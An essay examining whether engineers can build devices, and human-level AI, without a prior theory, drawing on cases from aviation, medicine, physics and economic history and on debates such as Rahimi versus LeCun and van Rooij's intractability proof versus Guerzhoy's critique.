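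The Wright brothers worked out from their own glider tests that the air-pressure coefficient *k* was about 0.0033, so the accepted figure had overstated lift by about 50 percent. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, with a balance made from hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire. They tried up to 200 miniature wings and measured about four dozen of them systematically. The glider they designed from these measurements in 1902 flew much as they expected, and their powered aeroplane followed in December 1903.

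The Wrights had no theory for calculating *C* for a new wing. Martin Kutta, a German mathematician, published the beginnings of one in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski gave a general formula in 1906. The brothers did not need either, because they could measure *C*. They did rely on Newton's mechanics, and they knew which quantities to measure because earlier experimenters had worked out the form of the equation.

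### Measurement in place of theory

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, called this method parameter variation in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). An engineer systematically changes the quantities that describe a device and its working conditions, and records how well the device performs each time. Vincenti's main example is William Durand and Everett Lesley's propeller tests at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. Engineers already had theories of the propeller, but these were not accurate enough for choosing between designs.

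Durand and Lesley began with 48 model propellers, which combined three pitches (roughly, how steeply the blades are angled) with two versions of each of four other features. In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, they added 16 models of other shapes and one with adjustable pitch. They ran each propeller at a range of speeds and calculated its efficiency, *TV*/*P*, where *T* is its thrust, *V* is the speed of the air and *P* is the power that turns the propeller.

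Models are useful only if their results hold for full-size propellers. For propellers of the same shape, efficiency depends mainly on the ratio *V*/(*nD*), where *V* is the airspeed, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter. A three-foot model can therefore stand in for a nine-foot propeller in the same wind if it turns three times as fast. Engineers can find this ratio from the units of the quantities involved, without knowing how air flows round a blade. Durand and Lesley checked the method in *Comparison of Tests on Airplane Propellers in Flight* by comparing five full-size propellers on an aeroplane with models of similar shape.

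Designers could then choose a suitable propeller from the charts. The charts did not explain why one blade was better than another, but they gave theorists data to account for. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the results to examine whether the usual physical account of propellers was sound.

The number of tests this method requires grows very quickly as engineers vary more features, and the results are reliable only for designs similar to those tested. An engineer who leaves out a feature that matters, or goes well beyond the range of the tests, may get no warning.

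### Ether and aspirin

In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient having neck surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. Morton knew little more than that ether dulled pain and that people recovered from it. Some people had inhaled it for amusement and noticed afterwards that they had hurt themselves without feeling it. In 1847 the London doctor John Snow described the stages a patient passes through and built an inhaler that controlled the dose. Around 1900 two researchers separately found that anaesthetics are stronger the more readily they dissolve in oil, which helped predict a drug's strength but did not explain how it worked. Scientists now think that anaesthetics act mainly on proteins in nerve cells, but they still disagree about the details.

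Aspirin also came into use before anyone understood how it worked. In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported that he had given powdered willow bark to about fifty people with fevers, nearly all of whom improved. He tried willow partly because it grows in damp places, where fevers were common, and he believed that cures often lie near the causes of disease. Chemists later identified the family of compounds responsible, and the German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. The pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

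Doctors also bled patients for some two thousand years, usually harming them. They had a theory that illness came from an imbalance of the body's fluids, but it was wrong, and they had no good test to correct it. Surgeons could tell at once if ether worked by whether the patient lay still. But a patient with a fever might recover with or without bleeding, and doctors rarely compared patients who were bled with those who were not.

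A good test does not always persuade people. Ignaz Semmelweis found in Vienna in 1847 that far fewer mothers died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the background paper to that year's Nobel Prize in economics, suggests that his ideas might have had an earlier impact if he had known about bacteria and been able to explain his results.

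### Nuclear weapons and the laser

Physicists, by contrast, built the atomic bomb largely from theory. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered by experiment in 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms, but nobody developed the bomb by improving smaller bombs of the same kind. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235 could sustain an explosive chain reaction. The correct figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but their calculation gave governments a reason to spend enormous sums on separating a material nobody had held in such quantities. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one of that design.

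The laser also began as a theory in physics. Albert Einstein worked out in 1917 that light can make an atom with extra energy release more light of the same colour. For a beam to grow stronger this way, more atoms must be in the higher energy state than in the lower one, which ordinary heating never produces. Charles Townes and his colleagues used the principle to amplify microwaves in 1954, and in 1958 he and Arthur Schawlow described how to do the same with light. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 from a ruby crystal. Other researchers had dismissed ruby because of a faulty measurement, which Maiman repeated and corrected, so experiment mattered too.

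People could improve steam engines by trial because a bad engine still pumped some water. But a lump of uranium that is too small does not explode at all, and a ruby with too few excited atoms produces no laser beam, so people would have been very unlikely to find the atomic bomb or the laser without theory. Language models are closer to steam engines, because a poor model still predicts some words correctly. Some abilities beyond the human level may have no partly working versions. If so, researchers would probably need theory to reach them, but nobody has shown that any particular ability is of this kind.

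### Alchemy, perpetual motion and a fallen bridge

Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to turn cheaper metals into gold with furnaces and acids, which cannot work because chemical reactions do not change the nucleus of an atom. Physicists turned mercury into gold in 1941 by bombarding it with neutrons, so the alchemists' aim was possible, but not by their methods. Inventors of perpetual motion machines were attempting something impossible, because a machine cannot keep doing work without a supply of energy. The Nobel Prize's background paper gives both as examples of effort that adequate scientific knowledge would have prevented.

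These failures matter to the argument about AI because human brains show only that human cognition is physically possible. Gold mines likewise showed that gold could exist, but not that anyone could make it in a furnace. Machine learning's measurable progress is a better reason for optimism about it, since alchemists never made gold even in small but increasing amounts.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, failed in a different way. It opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet, then the third longest in the world, and was much narrower and more flexible than other bridges of that length. The girders that stiffened its deck were only 8 feet deep, about 1/350 of the span, while the Golden Gate Bridge has trusses 25 feet deep, about 1/168 of its span. Four months after the Tacoma bridge opened, its deck began to twist in a wind of about 42 miles an hour and broke apart.

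Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, used an advanced theory to calculate how a suspension bridge bends under a steady load, including steady wind. But the theory left out how a moving deck changes the air flow around it, which can make the movement grow. This had not mattered on heavier bridges, so their success was no evidence that the new design was safe. Engineers tested the replacement bridge in a wind tunnel.

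*AI and World Models* (2026) concludes from engineering practice that people can have confidence in a device only if they combine testing with a manageable theory of it. This is too strong as a general rule. Doctors in 1900 had good reason to trust ether because of the evidence from a great many operations. But the bridge supports the narrower claim that a device's past success is little evidence of how it will perform in conditions unlike any in which it was tested, unless people know why it succeeded. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on a powerful AI system, but it is no reason to think nobody can build one.

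### The dispute over alchemy in machine learning

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he said in his speech that machine learning had become "alchemy", a growing collection of tricks that work well but that researchers understand poorly.

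Yann LeCun called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone understood them in theory, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. In his view, blaming the field for lacking a theory was like criticising Watt for not being Carnot. He explained that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he wrote, partly because nobody could prove that training them would work, although it did.

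LeCun's point about neural networks is his strongest, because a demand for theory may have delayed a successful method. But Rahimi had not asked researchers to wait for a theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical approaches are important and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help newcomers understand what experienced researchers do. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments rather than more mathematics. They objected to researchers who try things until a score improves and never find out why.

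One of their examples is that researchers often adjust a network's design until gradient descent trains it well. A faster method of reducing the training error can then give worse results on new data, because the researchers have in effect chosen the network to suit gradient descent. Someone who looked only at the final score could not tell whether it was due to the network, the training method or the combination.

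Rahimi was asking for something close to what Smeaton, Durand and Lesley did. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues later proposed that researchers remove an algorithm's parts one at a time to see whether the rest still works. Rahimi and LeCun therefore agreed that people can build before they understand. They disagreed about how carefully the field was experimenting, and LeCun's historical examples are not relevant to that.

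### How lists of successes mislead

Whether a device on LeCun's list came before its theory also depends on which theory he pairs it with. Radio came before information theory but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves to test that theory. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

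*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than LeCun and argues that for complex systems like language models, practice necessarily comes before theory and may stay ahead of it forever. It cites Watt, and also Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for light bulbs without asking why tungsten glows. But Edison's successful filaments were carbon, and he used the known laws of electric current to work out that they needed high resistance to keep the copper supply wires affordable. The paper is more convincing when it observes that no theory predicted how much language models would learn from predicting the next word. Still, a few cases in which practice came before theory don't show that it has to.

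A more general problem is that people remember inventions that worked. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups attempt something without a theory and 20 succeed, while 50 groups attempt something with a theory and 10 succeed. Two-thirds of the successes came without a theory, so a historian could truthfully write that devices usually precede their theories. Yet only 2% of the attempts without a theory succeeded, compared with 20% of those with one. LeCun's list is evidence about the share of successes that came without a theory, but predicting an invention requires knowing how often attempts without a theory succeed. Nobody has a complete enough record of failed attempts to calculate that rate.

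A list of only the bomb and the laser would mislead in the opposite direction. But one real case is enough to show that theory is *unnecessary* for building useful devices, so for that claim it does not matter how the examples were selected.

### Mokyr on why inventions stall

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into knowledge of how to do something, such as a recipe or a set of drawings, and knowledge of the natural regularities that make it work. In *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, Mokyr (2001) calls the second kind the *epistemic base* of a technique. The base is narrow if people know little more than that the technique works, and it widens as they learn why.

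In *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic growth*, Mokyr (2007) argues that people can invent things with a narrow base of knowledge but find it hard to keep improving them. Europeans made important advances in ships, firearms, pumps and textile machinery before 1750, he argues, but each time progress slowed almost to a stop. People who know why a device works can more easily repair it, adapt it and put it to new uses. They also know what will not work, so they waste less effort on experiments. Mokyr finds it striking that improvement sped up after 1820, whereas earlier waves of invention had died away. Science and technology had begun to advance each other. The steam engine, for example, led to thermodynamics, which led to the diesel engine.

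Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires, but the history is not settled. *Bottom-up or top-down* describes the role of formal science in the Industrial Revolution as still a matter of considerable controversy, and notes that unknown craftsmen made many small improvements that added up. Mokyr gives a case in which science helped little at first. Three eminent French scientists worked out the chemistry of steel in 1786, but their paper had no immediate practical result, and one historian judged that only people who already knew how to make steel could understand it.

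Mokyr's thesis implies that progress in machine learning should eventually slow if the field's epistemic base is narrow, and there are some reasons to think it is. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that testing in AI substitutes for understanding rather than following from it. He adds that doctors also work with incomplete theories, but that neural networks are harder to study than most complex systems because it is often unclear whether to explain their behaviour by single neurons, layers, training or data.

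But Mokyr counts reliable tables and catalogues, as well as explanations, as part of the base, and gives Beighton's table as an example. Machine learning's scaling laws are similar. They describe how a network's error falls as engineers increase its size, training data or training computation. In simplified form, the error is proportional to *C*⁻ᵇ, where *C* is the amount of computation and *b* is a small positive number found by experiment. If *b* were 0.05, each doubling of computation would reduce the error by about 3.4%. Nguyen reports that such laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so engineers can estimate the final error before they pay for a large training run. The laws do not explain why the error falls or indicate which abilities a model will have when it does.

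Mokyr expects a slowdown because ignorance makes experiments slow and expensive. Computers make many experiments cheap, so this concern is weaker for small networks. It still applies to the largest ones, because nobody can afford to train them hundreds of times, changing one feature each time. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) expects a mature theory to replace some of this trial and error, and cites the steam engine as a precedent. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) finds that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers accepted narrow tests of performance set by outsiders, but that this left the field concentrated on ever-larger deep learning models. If that approach stalls, researchers may have few well-developed alternatives.

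Even if progress stalls, Mokyr's thesis does not predict that it will stall below the human level. Newcomen's engine was wasteful and hard to improve, yet it could do the work of many horses. A technique stops improving when people can no longer find ways to improve it, and there is no general reason for this to happen at the level of what a person or an animal can do. Mokyr does not make a forecast, and he told Aventine that asking him how AI will change things is like asking Newcomen about the effects of his engine. But Mokyr (2025) describes AI as an excellent research assistant in the slides for his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*. If AI helps scientists find out why neural networks work, it could widen its own epistemic base.

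### Aircraft and birds

People who expect machines to exceed human cognition often compare them to aircraft, which outperform birds without flapping their wings. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks engineers must copy nature in detail, though it doesn't rule out learning from nature. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and he and his brother built a similar twist into their gliders to control them.

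Aircraft exceed birds in some ways but not in others. A peregrine falcon can dive at over 300 kilometres an hour, but an airliner cruises at about 900. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms, while a large cargo aircraft can carry more than 100 tonnes. Engineers have built small drones that do some of what birds do, but no single machine can land on a twig, find its own food, heal a damaged wing and raise young. By analogy, one would expect machines to exceed people greatly at some cognitive tasks and fall short at others, though they could still transform the world, as aircraft did.

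Engineers also know that aircraft are faster than birds because engines supply far more power than muscles. The corresponding claim about cognition needs its own reasons, such as the speed of computers or the amount of text a model can read, which may help with some abilities more than others.

"Flying" is also much easier to define than "thinking". Anything that stays up and travels through the air under its own power is flying, and nobody disputes that aeroplanes really fly, even though they are built differently from birds. The Wrights could measure lift and distance, and witnesses could see whether the machine had left the ground. People do not agree in the same way about what counts as thinking, so we cannot use the history of flight to settle whether a machine that solves a problem has thought about it.

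## Arguments that a theory of the mind must come first

Engineers improved the steam engine by trial, so anyone who thinks that nobody can build a mind that way has to explain what makes minds different. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists answer that a mind is too complex to engineer without an accurate mathematical model, or that a computer would need an impossibly long time to learn human behaviour from examples. Others argue more modestly that success on narrow tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence, or that researchers would do better to study how people think. Most of these arguments concern machines that think or behave like people, so they may not apply to a machine that only has to do better than people.

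### Complex systems and emulation

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can engineer a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds a person's. The book first appeared in 2022, and the second edition (2025) keeps the central argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
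2. The only way to engineer intelligence of at least the human level is to emulate that system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer such a machine.

This goes further than the claim that theory must come first, because Landgrebe and Smith think that the necessary theory is unobtainable.

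Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on much of its history and averaging over time loses important information. Conversation is one of their main examples. What Alice means by "fine" may depend on a quarrel ten years ago, so past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones, and they conclude that no adequate training data exist. They add that approximate models also fail, because their errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million becomes about as large as the quantity itself after twenty steps.

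Errors do grow like this in many systems, which is why nobody can forecast the weather in a particular town two months ahead. But a model that simulates two months of weather still produces realistic storms, even though they fall on the wrong days. Similarly, a machine would need an extremely accurate model of Alice to predict what she will say next month, but not to answer her questions well. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion even though its programmers could not predict his moves.

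In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the first edition, Rapaport (2023) makes a similar distinction. One system *simulates* another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same steps. Two programs that sort names by different methods simulate but don't emulate each other. Most AI researchers aim only at simulation, and they don't have to simulate any particular person, because human abilities cover a wide range and a machine need only fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith reject routes other than emulation, but Rapaport replies that they seem to equate intelligence with the brain, even though the dispute is about whether anything else can be intelligent.

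Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no *known* mathematical method can model complex systems, yet conclude that no method ever will. Turing proved that no method, known or unknown, can determine for every program whether it will stop, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They say that modeling complex systems would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems beyond full mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which people have built.

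A better version of the argument is based on the complexity of the world rather than the brain. Even a machine unlike a brain has to act among people, traffic and weather, and it will make mistakes if it cannot model them. Landgrebe and Smith therefore want self-driving cars to have the reliability that only a mathematical proof provides. But people drive without such a proof, using very incomplete models of the road and other drivers. A car that causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers do is better at driving, even if it sometimes crashes where no person would.

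Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose replies would suit a whole conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the first edition appeared, and Rapaport thinks its replies arguably do suit a whole conversation. Such a network does not identify the one thing a person would say. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) notes that it doesn't always give the same next word. A model that spreads probability over many suitable replies can converse well even though it would be very bad at predicting Alice's exact words.

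Landgrebe and Smith intend their argument to cover machines that exceed people as well as machines that match them. But its steps apply only to machines that emulate the brain, and a machine that exceeded people would not have to do that. Their point about growing errors is a better argument against promises that a machine will behave well in every situation.

### A proof about learning from human behaviour

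Landgrebe and Smith lack a formal proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists in principle, but they claim that nobody could find it in a realistic time by learning from examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample as many situations and human responses as she has time for, without errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed length *K*, such that

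Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of blind guessing, and *ε* is the margin by which Ingenia's program must beat it. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, guessing is right 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Both *ε* and Ingenia's chance of producing such a program may be small, as long as they do not shrink faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*³.

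Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable. A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*³. When *n* is 10, *n*³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, but 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that took a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to take that many. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for a huge family of problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve. Most experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

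The proof works by contradiction and starts from a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. Suppose a source produces pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* binary digits and *y* is 0 or 1. Somebody guarantees that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. It might seem easy to tell such different cases apart, but Hirahara proved that it is intractable. Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method, *M*. She could use it to tell them apart:

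1. She gives *M* pairs from the source, as if each *x* were a situation and each *y* a person's response.
2. She tests the program that *M* produces on new pairs.
3. She repeats this many times and keeps the best program.
4. If it clearly beats chance, a short program can predict *y*, so a perfect one must exist. If it does not, she concludes that no short program can.

All of these steps are fast, so *M* would give a fast solution to a problem that has none. Therefore *M* cannot exist.

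Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but gives the wrong response in exponentially many situations. They also reject the idea of learning one mental ability at a time. If engineers could quickly learn and combine the parts, they would have a fast way to learn the whole.

### Which examples the proof covers

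The proof depends on treating Hirahara's pairs as human behaviour. Ingenia needs a method that learns how people behave, but in the proof she applies it to pairs from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, which may look nothing like human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. If *M* must work for every such source, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Nobody has shown that an *M* required to work only for human behaviour would help with Hirahara's problem.

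Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. By the same reasoning, nobody could train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although researchers did so with great success in 2012. Nor could a network learn even the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than a medium grey.

A problem can be hard in general and still have easy cases. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of finding a combination of true and false statements that meets a list of conditions. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, and wants to meet four conditions:

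- Ann comes or Ben comes.
- Ann stays away or Cat comes.
- Cat stays away or Dan comes.
- Dan stays away or Ann stays away.

The host first tries inviting Ann. Cat must then come, so Dan must come, so Ann must stay away, which is a contradiction. Ann therefore stays away, Ben must come, and the host can meet the remaining conditions by leaving out Cat and Dan. This was quick because each condition has only two parts. When one part fails, the other must hold, so a single guess forces a chain of other choices. If the chain ends without a contradiction, the host can safely keep the guess. With 100 possible guests there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ guest lists, but the host never has to follow more than 200 chains.

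Suppose a host must find a guest list that meets a set of conditions. If a condition can have three parts, such as "Ann, Ben or Cat comes", the failure of one part still leaves a choice between two others, so the guesses can multiply. This general problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list of conditions. But the problem is easy when every condition has two parts, so a special case of an NP-hard problem can be easy. To prove that human behaviour is intractable to learn, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that learning it is one of the hard cases.

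There are good reasons to think that human behaviour is at least highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. Structure helps a learning method whose built-in assumptions, called its *inductive bias*, fit that structure. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits. If the rule could be anything, the answers for a million strings give no information about the rest. But if the learner correctly assumes that the rule copies one of the 20 digits, ten random examples have a more than 98% chance of eliminating the other 19.

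If no method can learn everything, engineers have to supply the right assumptions. Someone who thinks that theory must come first might look for them in a theory of the mind, which seems a natural source. But researchers can also find useful assumptions by trial, and the ones that helped networks recognise photographs were mainly about photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that people might never find an inductive bias good enough for human-level AI, but argues that nobody has proved they can't.

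Guerzhoy also considers possible defences of the proof. He says van Rooij treats it as significant that the proof covers only sources that a computer can sample efficiently. This limit excludes some sources but still allows ones that produce gibberish no person would utter. A stronger defence starts from the paper's remark that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, so human behaviour might include the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include people's written working, learning may become much easier. If they leave it out, the task can become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key, and failing at it would not make a machine less humanlike.

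This puts the burden of proof back on van Rooij and colleagues, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That is more cautious than the paper's abstract, where van Rooij and colleagues call creating human-level cognition intrinsically intractable. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that any claim about general intelligence is incomplete unless it specifies how often each kind of task occurs. This applies both to companies that claim to be close to building it and to people who claim to have proved it impossible.

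Van Rooij and colleagues advise cognitive scientists to revise any theory that implies people solve an intractable problem whenever they reason or plan, because people manage to do both. The same standard bears on their own theorem, since a definition of learning that makes sorting photographs intractable has probably left out whatever makes the task tractable.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had earlier raised a related worry, the frame problem. When Alice hears that her train is not running, she has to revise her belief about when she will get home, but not her belief about the capital of Peru. Checking every belief against every piece of news would take far too long, and in general the problem is intractable. But Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. A machine could also get by with a method that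 usually works.

Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce beings that use language as people do, then either evolution succeeded by astronomical luck or the usual assumptions about hard problems are false, and he finds it easier to doubt the assumptions. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that producing human intelligence is intractable by *any* method. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because their argument is about learning from examples of human behaviour, and evolution did not work that way.

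Even a repaired version of the theorem would apply only to imitation. A response is correct under its definition if a person might have given it, so a machine that gave a better answer than any person would count as a failure. No theorem about learning to behave like people could have ruled out AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games.

### Narrow successes and the first-step fallacy

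In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tries to explain why people keep expecting human-level AI too soon. In 1960, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Mitchell blames such forecasts on our limited understanding of intelligence, and describes four fallacies that follow from it. She does not argue that human-level AI is impossible.

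One mistake is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single scale, so that any progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps of this kind.

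A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon, but its method stops working at the top of the tree. Whether a success is a first step therefore depends on how far its method can go. Deep Blue's way of scoring chess positions was useless for anything except chess, so its victory was very weak evidence about general intelligence. A single language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, with little or no redesign for each. This is better evidence that the method extends to new tasks, though it doesn't show that the method has no limit.

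The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. He thought people find perception and movement easy because evolution spent a very long time perfecting them. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's reply that charades would be much harder for a machine. If she is right, a machine's success at tasks people find difficult is little evidence of how much work remains.

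One of the other two fallacies is to treat the name of a program or test as evidence of what the program can do. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers misled themselves by naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND", and suggested that they try "G0034" and see whether anyone was still convinced that the program understood. Mitchell makes the same complaint about tests with names such as "reading comprehension", which a program may pass by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. The other fallacy is to assume that intelligence can be separated from the body, which Mitchell doubts, as Dreyfus did.

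Some of her examples are out of date. In 2021 she listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now converse fluently. Companies had promised self-driving cars by 2020 and failed to deliver them, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Poor understanding can also make people too pessimistic. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional, but AlphaGo did it in two.

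The fallacies Mitchell identifies are a reason to be less certain about what the success of present machines implies. They do not show that a theory of the mind must come first, and they do not contradict the claim that machines can exceed people at particular tasks, which Mitchell accepts.

### Reverse-engineering people

A more practical argument is that studying people is the best way to make progress, because they are the only known example of general intelligence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* reports that many experts consider psychology the key to AI's full potential. Brenden Lake and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They argued that people learn more from less data because they build models of how the world works, starting from an early grasp of objects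 and of other people's goals. They thought copying people would help most with tasks that people are especially good at, but did not claim that engineers had to do so.

One of their examples was learning to recognise a new handwritten letter after seeing it once. Lake and two colleagues had written a program that treated each letter as a sequence of pen strokes. When it had to find another example of the letter among twenty characters, it made errors about 3% of the time, compared with about 5% for people and considerably more for the neural networks of the day. In this case a theory of how people write had produced a better program.

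Their other example was *Frostbite*, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After training for the equivalent of 924 hours, a DeepMind network scored less than a tenth as much as people who had practised for two hours. Later versions nearly matched people but needed just as much training. Lake and colleagues added that a person could immediately switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would need retraining.

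Machines have since overtaken people at *Frostbite*. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, although it needed far more practice than any person. A year later EfficientZero averaged nearly twice the human score on 26 games after only two hours' play on each, though it did badly at *Frostbite*. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which supports Lake and colleagues' view that such models matter. But it learned those models by gradient descent, without anyone having to describe how people play.

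The same has happened with another ability that Lake and colleagues emphasised, combining familiar parts in new ways. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary type of network on a long series of puzzles with invented words. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", the network had to work out "dax fep". It did about as well as people. The researchers had designed the puzzles to teach this skill, so their knowledge of human thinking did help, but they used it to create the training material rather than to design the network.

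*What cognitive science can learn from AI* suggests that this pattern arises because the best solution to a small, artificial problem may not be the best one for a system that learns from rich, large-scale experience. A system that has to do many tasks may also solve each of them differently from one built for that task alone. Researchers who design a small problem to illustrate their own theory are especially likely to miss these differences. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* argues that cognitive science is most useful for its methods, such as designing careful experiments and ruling out other explanations of a result. It also recommends taking broad inspiration from the behaviour of people and animals.

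Lake and colleagues were right that people learn from much less data than machines do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train large language models on many trillions. This difference in efficiency matters most where data are scarce, as in a new branch of science, and a better theory of human learning might help a great deal there. But where data are plentiful or a computer can generate its own, a machine that learns inefficiently can still outdo a person.

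### LeCun's objection to language models

Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, still maintains that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He defended building before understanding in his dispute with Rahimi, so he is objecting to this one method rather than arguing that theory must come first. He argues that intelligent action requires a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change and how different actions would affect it. He doubts that a machine can acquire a good one by predicting text.

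One of his reasons is that errors accumulate. A language model produces its answer one word or piece of a word at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, this is less than 1%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. If the model corrects nine mistakes out of ten, *e* falls to 0.001 and the probability rises to about 61%. Developers now train models to check their work and start again when something has gone wrong, so the formula is a poor guide to what these models can do.

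LeCun also compares text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about a byte a second, the child has received some 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest models. But many of those bytes are redundant, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. People who are blind from birth also grow up as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun can reasonably answer that they still touch things and move around, but that makes the amount of visual data less important than the experience of acting on the world.

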